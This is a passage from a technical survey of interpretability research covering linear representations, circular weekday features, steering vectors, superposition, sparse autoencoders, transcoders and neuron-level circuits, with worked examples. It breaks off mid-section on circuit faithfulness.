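The vector that represents a feature can differ from the vector that reads it, though researchers often speak of "the direction" of a feature as if the two were the same. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) calls the first a representation vector and the second a probe vector. Suppose a network adds (1, 0) for "cat" and (1, 1) for "happy". A text with "cat" at strength 1 and "happy" at strength 0.5 then produces (1.5, 0.5). The probe (1, −1) returns 1 for "cat" and the probe (0, 1) returns 0.5 for "happy". Both readings are exact, even though the representation vectors are only 45° apart, because each probe is at right angles to the other feature's representation vector.

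When there are more features than dimensions, the probes inevitably pick up some interference. Suppose at most k of m possible features are active at a time. If later stages can use any procedure to recover them, a number of dimensions that grows as k log(m/k) is enough, by a classical result in signal processing. Garg and colleagues prove that if a single dot product has to recover each feature, the number of dimensions must grow at least as fast as (k²/log k) · log(m/k), and that k² log m is enough.

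In the proof that k² log m dimensions are enough, each feature gets a random vector with entries of ±1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, and the same vector serves as its probe. Once d is around (log m)/μ², the dot products between all pairs of vectors are below a small number μ. With k active features, the interference adds up to at most kμ. Keeping the error below ε therefore requires μ = ε/k, or about k² log m / ε² dimensions.

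Doubling the number of active features thus roughly doubles the required width in the first case and nearly quadruples it in the second. The difference matters because a neuron in the next layer begins with a dot product, so linear access is the kind the network can use in one step. In both cases the number of possible features can grow exponentially with the width. The bounds describe the best possible arrangement, which a trained model may not come close to.

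Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which representations they treat as the same. If the coordinates of the hidden states are changed by a matrix A, a steering vector v becomes Av, but a probe w must become (A⁻¹)ᵀw to give the same readings. Software stores both as lists of d numbers, so it is easy to compare them by cosine or to add probe weights to a hidden state. Both operations depend on how angles are defined, and the second also depends on how lengths are defined.

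A claim is stronger when fewer transformations would leave it true. Any invertible linear map keeps a concept on a line or in a plane, but only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling also preserve angles, and scaling changes lengths. A claim about cosines is therefore stronger than the claim that a concept has a direction. Yao and colleagues point to a well-known study of refusal, which added a vector at its full length in one experiment and removed only the component along its direction in another. The study presented both as evidence for one refusal direction, although the vector's length matters only in the first.

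Yao and colleagues accept that a trained model's angles are facts about that model, since it has one particular set of weights. But they argue that a researcher who wants to say more should show that the angles recur when the model is trained again, which few studies do. Some linear properties may pass such a test. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, cites a theorem that, under specific conditions, a linear property holds either in all models with the same output probabilities or in none of them.

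### Black and white, or mine and yours

Othello is a board game in which two players place black and white discs. Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a small GPT model trained on records of Othello games, and trained linear probes to read the board from its hidden states. Probes that distinguished the discs of the player about to move from those of the opponent ("mine" and "yours") reached 99% accuracy at the fourth layer. Lee and colleagues report that probes for black against white reached 62–75%, which on its own might suggest that the model represents the board non-linearly.

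The two descriptions contain the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black exactly when m and t are equal. Suppose the hidden state h is m·u + t·v for two fixed vectors u and v. A probe computes w·h + b and classifies the disc as black if the result is positive.

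The cases m = t = 1 and m = t = −1 both mean black. Their hidden states are opposites, so their scores add up to 2b, and b must be positive. The cases m = 1, t = −1 and m = −1, t = 1 both mean white. Their scores also add up to 2b, so b must be negative. No linear probe can satisfy both conditions, although a probe for m is easy to find as long as u and v point along different lines.

Whether a representation counts as linear therefore depends on the feature someone asks about. It also depends on the data. In positions where Black is about to move, "black" and "mine" are the same thing, so a probe that sees only such positions could read the colours perfectly well. A failed probe may just mean that the researcher chose a variable that is natural for people and awkward for the network. (Whether such a model has a model of the game is a further question.)

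Defenders of the strong form can therefore try to answer many counterexamples by looking for another description in which the same hidden states are linear. But the strong form becomes hard to refute if any redescription is allowed, so researchers have to say in advance what counts as a single feature.

### Days of the week on a circle

Engels and colleagues proposed calling a feature with several dimensions reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be an example of independent parts, and dog breeds, with one axis for each breed, are an example of parts that are never active together.

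A circle does not split in either way. Whatever axes one chooses, knowing a point's first coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the second, so the coordinates aren't independent. If the seven days of the week lie on a circle, at most two of them can have zero in a given coordinate, because a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Real data never fit these definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how reducible a feature is.

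To search for irreducible features, they grouped the directions that sparse autoencoders had learned and examined the part of the hidden states that each group reconstructs. In GPT-2, they found the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century arranged in order around circles. In Mistral 7B, they found the same for the days and the months. By their measures, the days in GPT-2 were less reducible than the typical group.

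A circle suits questions such as "What day is two days after Saturday?". Put Monday at an angle of 0° on a circle of radius 1 and each later day 360/7 = 51.4° further round, so that Saturday is at 257.1°. Going two days forward means turning by 102.9°, which leads to 360°, the position of Monday. In coordinates, Saturday is (−0.223, −0.975), and turning a point (x, y) by an angle θ gives

(x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ)

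Here cos θ = −0.223 and sin θ = 0.975, so the result is (1, 0), which is Monday. On a number line running from 0 (Monday) to 6 (Sunday), Saturday plus two would be 7, and the model would need an extra step to convert that to 0.

Adding a fixed vector, as in the analogy tests, doesn't work on the circle. The vector from Monday to Wednesday is (−1.223, 0.975). Adding it to Saturday should give Monday, but it gives (−1.446, 0), which is outside the circle on the side opposite Monday, halfway between Thursday and Friday. Moving two days later on the circle requires multiplying by a matrix, because no single steering vector works for every day.

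To test whether models use the circle in this way, Engels and colleagues intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models answered questions about days and months. They concluded that the circles are the fundamental unit of computation in these tasks. However, later work by Feucht and colleagues (2026) indicates that a model can represent a cyclic concept on a circle without using the circle for the computation.

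### The reply that a circle lies in a plane

Many researchers answered that a circle is not a counterexample, because it lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace. One linear probe can recover the horizontal coordinate and another the vertical one, and patching both coordinates together replaces one day with another. After an earlier version of their paper prompted this discussion, Engels and colleagues agreed, writing that their features are linear in that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and non-linear only in that this subspace has more than one dimension.

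The reply keeps most of the linear tools but drops the claim that one direction represents one concept and the length along it represents the amount. It also doesn't specify what shape the points form in the plane, and the rotation from Saturday to Monday depends on that shape.

The claim that a feature lies in some linear subspace is uninformative by itself. The average vectors for the seven days of the week always fit into six dimensions around their common mean, just as three points always fit into a plane. The finding is that most of their structure fits into only two dimensions. For a feature with thousands of values, such a claim is more informative, but only if it includes the number of dimensions.

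The distinctions Yao and colleagues draw are useful here too. An invertible linear map can stretch a circle into an ellipse. If such maps count as only redescribing a representation, then the fact that the days lie in a plane is a property of the representation, but the fact that they lie on a circle is not. The maps preserve the order of the days around the loop. There is also still a matrix that moves each day forward two places, although it is no longer an ordinary rotation.

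### Other curved and layered codes

The reply does not work for a code that Csordás and colleagues (2024) found in gated recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time. They trained the networks to repeat a sequence of tokens. The networks used a different scale to store the token at each position, and the resulting layers are called "onion" representations.

In a simplified version, a network stores two digits as a single number, the first digit plus a tenth of the second, so that 3 and 7 become 3.7. To read the second digit, it first has to identify the first and subtract it. No linear function can read the second digit, because it would have to return 7 for both 3.7 and 4.7. A linear function that returns the same value for two different numbers is constant, so it would also return 7 for 3.8, whose second digit is 8. Both digits use the same direction, so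 no choice of subspaces separates them. This refutes the strong form as a claim about neural networks in general, but it does not show that transformers trained on text use such codes.

Shai and colleagues (2024) found a more intricate shape that is still linear in one respect. They trained a transformer on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits tokens. An observer who sees only the tokens can calculate a probability for each hidden state. With three hidden states, these probabilities correspond to a point in a triangle, and every new token moves the point according to Bayes' rule. For some processes, the possible points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues predicted that the transformer's activations would contain this fractal, and they found it.

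Each corner of the triangle stands for certainty about one hidden state. An activation inside the triangle is p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃, where the p's are the probabilities of the hidden states and the v's are the corners. The probabilities are therefore linear features, although the combinations that occur form a fractal. Engels and colleagues consider this a clear example of a feature that needs several dimensions, but in a toy setting.

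Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, handles the realistic task of breaking lines in fixed-width text. To do this, the model must track the number of characters in the current line. The hidden states for successive counts lie on a smooth curve in a few dimensions. In their account, attention heads twist this curve to compare the count with the line width, and the model uses the result to determine whether the next word will fit.

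A curve might represent character counts better than a straight line for simple geometric reasons. Along a straight line, the dot product with any vector rises or falls steadily, so a neuron that applies a threshold to one dot product can respond to "more than 40 characters" but not to "about 40 characters". On a circle, every point has the largest dot product with some direction, so a single neuron can respond to a narrow range around any count. A curve that bends through several dimensions also keeps distant counts well apart without making the vectors very long.

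### Neural geometry and the space between the days

Goodfire, an interpretability research company, published a research agenda on such shapes in May 2026. Its opening post, *The World Inside Neural Networks*, argues that "geometric structures are the data structures of neural networks", and gives examples including months, colours and character counts. It says months form a circle because neighbouring months appear in similar contexts in text. Goodfire uses "linear" for the view that a concept is a direction and its intensity is a length along that direction, but acknowledges that other definitions allow curves. Goodfire is therefore disputing the claim that features are lines, and someone who thinks features occupy low-dimensional subspaces could accept much of the agenda.

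Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) ran the agenda's main experiment on language models, described in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B simple questions about days, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?". For each possible answer, they averaged the hidden states at layer 28, and they drew a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities. They then replaced the hidden state with points on a path from one answer to another, either along the first curve or on the straight line that ordinary steering follows.

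Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved through Tuesday and Wednesday. On straight lines it jumped between answers that aren't neighbours, and sometimes unrelated tokens became more likely than any answer near the path. On the ideal circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is 0.22 from the centre, while every day is 1 from it. The first two columns of numbers below give the average distance between the outputs on each path and the curve of natural outputs. The last two give the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along the output curve.

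| Task | Output distance, curved path | Output distance, straight path | Correlation, curved | Correlation, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The steering comparison favours the curve by design. Wurgaft and colleagues drew the curve from Monday to Thursday so that it passes through or near the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, so it isn't surprising that the model answers "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" on the way. Their reverse experiment is less open to this objection. They specified a smooth path of outputs and searched for hidden states that would produce it. The states they found followed the activation curve better than a straight line. For weekdays, the R² was 0.77 for the curve and 0.42 for the line, but for ages it was only 0.47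 and 0.24.

Neither experiment shows that the points between two days mean anything. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in three models, including Llama 3.1 8B, in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They moved the hidden state of a weekday around the ring at layer 2, early in the model, and measured the effect near the end. Small movements changed little near a real day but a lot between two days, so the effect came in steps. The regions where the model was least sensitive, one for each day, extended inwards and outwards from the ring like spokes. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother result, in line with Wurgaft and colleagues. That late in the model, though, the hidden state mostly encodes the coming output, so mixing two states may simply mix two answers.

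Engels and colleagues had suggested that the positions between the days might encode the time of day, because phrases about early or late hours shift a day towards its neighbour. Gupta and colleagues found that clock times shifted a day by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of a similar size. When the model had to predict the hour of a train, moving the day along the ring hardly changed the answer. Moving it the same distance in a direction outside the ring, taken from the difference between late and early hours, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

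They also looked at 49,678 excerpts from web text that end in a weekday. The hidden states formed seven clusters with empty space between them. In sentences that express uncertainty between two days, the uncertainty mostly moved the state along a spoke rather than from one spoke to the next.

This brings the description partly back to directions. Each spoke is a direction, and the distance along it seems to reflect how definite the day is. The seven directions share a plane and lie in calendar order, which the simple linear picture doesn't predict, but they behave more like seven separate states than like positions on a continuous circle. Part of the effect arises because weekdays are separate tokens. When Gupta and colleagues excluded all weekday names from the output, the pattern weakened but did not disappear. Character counts and people's ages have far more possible values than weekdays,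 so the result may not carry over to their curves.

### Unreliable steering vectors

If concepts were simple directions, adding a direction should have much the same effect in every context. To test this, researchers usually take pairs of prompts, one that shows a behaviour and one that doesn't, and subtract the second prompt's hidden state from the first's. The average of these differences is the direction they add, called the steering vector.

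Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigated which properties of the activations predict successful steering, using Llama 2 7B Chat, a 2023 model, and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering works on average for many behaviours, but the size of the effect varies from question to question, and earlier studies had found that it can be negligible or even go in the wrong direction. Braun found that steering was more reliable where the individual differences pointed in similar directions and where the two kinds of prompt were well separated along the steering vector.

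The average fails completely for the circle of days. The seven differences between each day and the next form a closed loop, so they add up to zero, and their average, the steering vector for "one day later", is the zero vector even though every step is perfectly regular. Here the differences point in different directions because the representation is curved.

Braun likewise concludes that steering fails when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour. This is plausible, but the correlations allow other explanations. The pairs of prompts may differ in more than the behaviour, or the model may not have one representation of something as broad as a personality trait. In either case, the differences would vary in direction even without any curvature. Braun also found that seven ways of writing the training prompts gave steering vectors that pointed in different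 directions but worked about equally well, which casts doubt on the idea that each behaviour has one true direction. Checking how closely the differences align is still useful before relying on a steering vector.

### Making the hypothesis testable

Lee and colleagues argue that the weak form, which most papers refer to, hardly qualifies as a hypothesis. Anyone can dismiss a counterexample by saying that the feature wasn't one of the "some". Supporting examples don't add up to a general claim either, because a result about gender in pairs of nouns isn't evidence about gender bias in sentences, and a result for one model may not hold for another. Yet many papers cite the hypothesis to justify linear probes or steering for layers and features that nobody has tested.

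They propose that every claim should name the model, layer, feature and data it covers, set a tolerance for error, and say whether it is about how the model forms a representation or how the model uses it. A claim this specific can be shown to be false. In the Othello model, for example, the claim that concepts are directions holds for "mine" and "yours" but not for "black" and "white".

Lee and colleagues describe a partial explanation, from Merullo and colleagues (2025), for why some features pass and others don't. Merullo and colleagues tested whether a linear map leads from the hidden state of a subject to that of an object, for instance from a country to its capital, in GPT-J and OLMo 7B. Such maps tended to exist where the subject and object often occur together in the training data, and to be missing where they rarely do, as with companies and their chief executives. It is still unknown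 whether the frequency causes the linear structure.

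## Superposition and sparse features

A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. This neuron's activity reveals little about the input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) reports that neurons with one clear meaning seem to be rare in large language models.

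The superposition hypothesis accepts that features are directions and adds that a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap and cannot all be at right angles to each other. The overlap does little harm as long as most features are absent from most inputs. The network then behaves roughly like a much larger one in which every feature has its own neuron.

### Three features in two dimensions

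The toy model of Elhage and colleagues compresses a list x of feature strengths into a shorter vector h = Wx and then tries to recover the list:

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. With three features and two dimensions, the directions can be 120° apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.866) and (−0.5, −0.866). The dot product of any two is cos 120° = −0.5.

If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, then h = (1, 0) and Wᵀh = (1, −0.5, −0.5). The two values of −0.5 are interference from the overlap. With b = 0, the ReLU turns them into zeros, and the output (1, 0, 0) matches the input. If the first two features are active together, Wᵀh = (0.5, 0.5, −1), and the output is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which has both features at half their strength. If all three are active, their directions cancel and the output is zero.

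The triangle's error therefore depends on how often features are active together. Suppose each feature is active at strength 1 with probability p, independently of the others. The squared error is 0.5 when two are active and 3 when all three are, so the average error is 1.5p²(1 − p) + 3p³. Giving two features a dimension each and dropping the third has an average error of p. For p = 0.05, the average error is 0.004 with the triangle and 0.05 with a feature dropped. For p = 0.9, the errors are 2.3 and 0.9, so dropping a feature is better.

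Whether storing a feature helps also depends on its importance, the number by which the toy model's loss multiplies that feature's squared error. At p = 0.05, storing the third feature lowers the total loss only if it is at least about a twentieth as important as the other two. Below that, the added error on the other two outweighs the benefit.

Trained toy models show the same trade-off. When Elhage and colleagues trained a model to compress two features into one dimension, it either dropped the second feature, gave it the dimension to itself, or stored it in the opposite direction to the first. The outcome changed abruptly as sparsity and importance varied. Five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, formed a regular pentagon in two dimensions. Neighbours in a pentagon interfere by +0.31, which a ReLU alone doesn't remove, so the model learned a slightly negative bias b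 to remove it. Without the ReLU, storing more features than dimensions has no benefit.

These experiments show that superposition can arise in training, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. Polysemantic neurons don't prove it either, because they can arise without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, which never occur together and each predict a different next token. If the neuron responds only to A, the model is certain after A and has to guess among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 = 0.82. If it responds to both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2 = 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. (A broader case against superposition, made in 2026, returns to neurons and weights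 as the units.)

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If activations are sums of a few directions out of a large set, the next problem is to find that set. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns it from a large collection of activation vectors, without any labels. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, it works as follows:

1. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer row of numbers, f = ReLU(W(x − c) + b). Each number is the activity of one dictionary entry, called a latent.
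2. The decoder gives each latent a direction d of length 1 and adds the directions up in proportion to their activity, which gives the reconstruction x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …
3. Training adjusts all these weights to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …). The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises activity, so that most latents are zero for any one input.

Later sparse autoencoders enforce sparsity differently. A TopK autoencoder, for instance, keeps only the k most active latents and sets the rest to zero. After training, a person or another language model reads the texts on which a latent is most active and labels the latent.

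In the triangle example, the autoencoder would receive only the two-dimensional vectors h. If the features rarely occur together, nearly all of these vectors lie along three arms, and a dictionary with one latent per arm reconstructs each of them with a single active latent.

### Early successes

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512-neuron feed-forward layer of a one-layer transformer. The SAEs had between 512 and 131,072 latents. Most of the latents they examined were easier to interpret than the neurons. Because training used only the activations, each latent's effect on the model's output was a separate check on its label. They also found similar latents in different models, which they took as a sign that features exist beyond a single model. But they left open whether models are fundamentally composed of features or features are only a convenient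 description.

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Their best-known latent was active for pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and mentions of it in several languages. When they held the latent's activation far above its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. This shows that the latent's direction can influence the output in a way that fits its label, but not that the model normally computes with that direction as a unit. *EIS XIII*, a critical review from the same month, described the work as a set of illustrative examples and cherry-picked demonstrations. It argued that they did not yet show SAEs to be competitive for finding and fixing problems in models.

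### From transcoders to attribution graphs

An SAE describes a vector at one place in the model, but not how a feed-forward layer turns one vector into the next. A latent before the layer can affect a latent after it through thousands of neurons, and the size of the effect changes with the input. A transcoder avoids this by imitating the layer. It has the same parts as an SAE, but its loss compares its output with the layer's output instead of with its own input:

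‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) use transcoders to connect features in different layers. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector, used to compute its activity from the input, and a decoder vector, which is multiplied by that activity and added to the output. An earlier feature's direct contribution to a later one is its activity times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. If these vectors are (2, 1) and (1, −1), the dot product is 1, so an activity of 3 contributes 3. Of the two factors, only the activity depends on the prompt.

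Researchers can learn something about a feature by comparing it with the model's token embeddings, without running the model on any text. For one feature in GPT-2, the token embeddings with the highest dot products were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to surnames, mainly Polish ones. In a blind comparison on another model, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 SAE latents.

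*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps to reconstruct the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing every feed-forward layer with these reconstructions gives a replacement model. The largest replacement model for an 18-layer language model predicted the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were fairly hard: the original's top prediction was correct but had a probability below 80%.

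To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues make the replacement model's final output match the original's exactly. They fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the original run and add an error term wherever a reconstruction differs from the true output. Each feature's input, before its threshold, is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error terms. An attribution graph shows these contributions as edges leading to one output token. Complete graphs can have millions of edges, so a program removes the parts with little influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%.

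One of their prompts was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completed with "DAG". In the graph, separate paths start from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path leads to features that promote the first letter of that word in the right position, and then to features that promote "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects the attention weights, which the method holds fixed but doesn't explain. A few months later, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) added an explanation of attention weights to the graphs. According to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have also replicated and extended the method.

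The error terms guarantee that the replacement model's output exactly matches the original's, so the match doesn't show that a graph is correct. The replacement may reach the same output by a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed the original model's activations along features' directions and checked whether other features and the output changed as the graph predicted. The results generally agreed with the predictions in direction and pattern, with some deviations.

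### Splitting, absorption and composite latents

A latent often splits into several when the dictionary is made larger. If latents were the model's own units, a larger dictionary should keep them and add missing ones. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, that split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded text in a larger dictionary. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) argues that splitting need not be a problem, because a single latent for words that start with L is sometimes more useful than separate ones for upper and lower case, and sometimes less useful.

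They consider a related failure, called absorption, more serious. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" as a vector u and "short" as a vector v, both of length 1 and at right angles. The token "short" then produces u + v. A dictionary with latents u and v needs an activity of 1 from each, so the sparsity penalty is 2λ. If the second latent points along u + v instead, it alone can reconstruct the vector with an activity of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favors a dictionary whose "starts with S" latent is inactive on "short".

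Chanin and colleagues found this case in Gemma-2-2B. A latent that seemed to detect words starting with S was active on the other S-words in a test prompt but not on "short", where a latent for the word "short" was active instead. Ablating the "short" latent strongly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter, but had no significant effect once they had removed the latent's "starts with S" component. They found absorption in every SAE they tested on language models, including hundreds of published ones. Anyone who relied on a single latent to detect deception, for example, could miss cases without any warning.

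Absorption is evidence of a flaw in sparse autoencoders, not evidence against the hypothesis that models represent sparse features linearly. Chanin and colleagues also produced absorption in artificial data made of perfectly linear, sparse features by letting one feature occur only when another did.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared dictionaries of different sizes for the same layer of GPT-2 by moving latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some latents improved the reconstruction because they added information the smaller dictionary had missed. Others made it worse because they repeated information it already had, but these could replace similar latents in the smaller dictionary. Some of the replacements resembled several of the smaller dictionary's latents at once. For example, a small dictionary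 might have separate latents for "blue" and "square", while a large one has a single latent for "blue square", because one active latent is sparser than two.

They then trained a second autoencoder on the latents' directions. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The decomposition explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

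These results count strongly against treating any one dictionary as the list of a model's features, but they count against the superposition hypothesis only if it requires a unique list. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether such a list exists, and they advise trying several dictionary sizes and using the one that suits the task.

### Good scores on random networks

Much of the support for SAEs comes from how easy their latents are to label. Researchers measure this by having a language model write a label for a latent, then having the same model or another one use the label to predict where the latent is active. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this test to Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and to copies with random weights. In the largest model, the scores for the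 trained and random versions overlapped. When they gave each occurrence of a token a new random embedding, the scores fell almost to chance.

The gap between trained and random versions was larger in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference for their one-layer model. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks mostly respond to a single token, while those from trained networks respond to a wider range of tokens in later layers. They stress that SAEs may still find learned features in trained models. Text has a sparse structure because most words are absent from most sentences, and random layers may preserve that structure.

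The result therefore undermines a kind of evidence more than it undermines SAEs themselves. It also weakens one argument for superposition, because finding a sparse dictionary that fits a model's activations and has readable labels doesn't show that training produced those features.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the sparse autoencoder (SAE). With the decoder directions frozen at random values, one type of SAE explained 58% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's activations, compared with 85% after full training. But in another type, the best single latent identified concepts such as sentiment with an accuracy of 0.70 whether or not the directions were frozen. A looser version let the directions move but kept each at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. It explained 79% of the variance and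 scored 0.88 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 after full training.

The looser version still leaves considerable room for learning, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a meaningful direction at right angles to that point. By comparison, two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only 0.02. The fully frozen version is therefore the better test, and its results are mixed.

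Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, three of four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all of them common. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 43%, and 99.9% when all features were equally common. This is a hard test, since random directions in 100 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.1, so 20 active features disturb the reading of any one by around 0.1 × √20 = 0.45. But the data satisfied the superposition hypothesis by design, so the failure again lies with the SAEs. The result also shows that good reconstruction is weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right directions.

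### What the dictionaries leave out

Every dictionary leaves part of the activations unexplained. In an attribution graph, this part appears as error nodes, which have no incoming edges, so any path traced back to one ends there. Leask and colleagues' measurements suggest that larger dictionaries shrink the unexplained part only slowly. Increasing the number of latents 128-fold, from 768 to 98,304, lowered the squared error from 2.72 to 1.14.

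This objection might apply to the superposition hypothesis as well as the tool. The error could consist of rare features that a larger dictionary would include. It could also contain structure that isn't a sparse sum of directions, such as the layered codes found in recurrent networks, in which case superposition would be an incomplete account of what models store. Researchers can't tell which is true from the size of the error alone.

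In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that probes on SAE latents did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. The tests included types of jailbreak (wording meant to get around a model's safeguards) that were absent from the training data. Linear probes on the full activations were nearly perfect, even on these new jailbreaks. A probe on a single latent couldn't even fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of prompt but clearly worse on new ones, although the researchers had expected probes on a few latents to generalise well because they should pick up fewer accidental patterns. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap between the SAE probes and the ordinary ones. Linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than probes on the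 original activations, so the reconstruction had lost relevant information.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also found no way of adding SAEs to standard probing methods that consistently improved results under difficult conditions. Smith and colleagues deprioritized basic SAE research, and Nanda (2025) later described his team's wider move away from fully reverse-engineering models in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

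Probing may be a poor test of SAEs because a probe starts from a concept the researcher already has, while an SAE can reveal concepts nobody was looking for. Smith and colleagues used SAEs to discover that harmful and harmless prompts in their data differed in irrelevant formatting, and they still recommend SAEs for exploring unexplained behaviour. However, Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods were about as good at detecting such flaws in data. Smith and colleagues also suggest that some of the faults of SAEs can be fixed, citing Matryoshka SAEs, a newer variant that seems to reduce absorption and composite latents considerably.

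The probing results are weak evidence against superposition itself. Harmful intent may be a mixture of many features, in which case no small set of latents should capture it, or it may be a single feature that the SAE failed to learn. The linear probes' success supports the idea that models represent harmful intent along a direction, which superposition also assumes.

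## Neurons and weights as the units of description

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders describe a model in units that a second network has learned. These units change with the size of the dictionary and always leave part of the activation unexplained. Neurons and weights, by contrast, are parts of the model itself. Most researchers stopped using neurons as units of description because so many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. Some work from 2026 suggests that they gave up on neurons too early, and another line of research divides up the weights instead.

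### Circuits made of neurons

The output of a feed-forward layer is a sum of fixed vectors, one for each neuron:

m = h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₙdₙ

Here h₁ is the activation of the first neuron and d₁ is the vector that neuron adds, a column of the layer's second matrix (the down-projection). A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction has much the same form, but these vectors are the model's own weights, so the sum has no reconstruction error. In Llama 3.1 8B, each layer has 14,336 neurons and each vector has 4,096 coordinates.

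*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier comparisons between neurons and autoencoder latents used the coordinates of m, where the down-projection has already mixed the neurons. One active neuron changes nearly all 4,096 coordinates, so a circuit built from them may need thousands of nodes to capture that neuron's effect. The activations h₁, h₂ and so on form a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture's non-linear function encourages features to line up with these coordinates. The coordinates of m and of the residual stream are not privileged in this way.

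Arora and colleagues compared the two on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The model should give "are" a higher logit than "is" after "The parents", and a lower one after "The parent". The prompts follow four templates, some of which put other words between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". The researchers used 300 pairs of prompts to choose the most influential nodes, then tested the resulting circuits on 40 other pairs.

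They scored each circuit in two ways. Let D be the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one. To test a circuit, they fix every node outside it at its average activation and measure D again. The circuit's faithfulness is

(D(circuit) − D(nothing)) / (D(model) − D(nothing))

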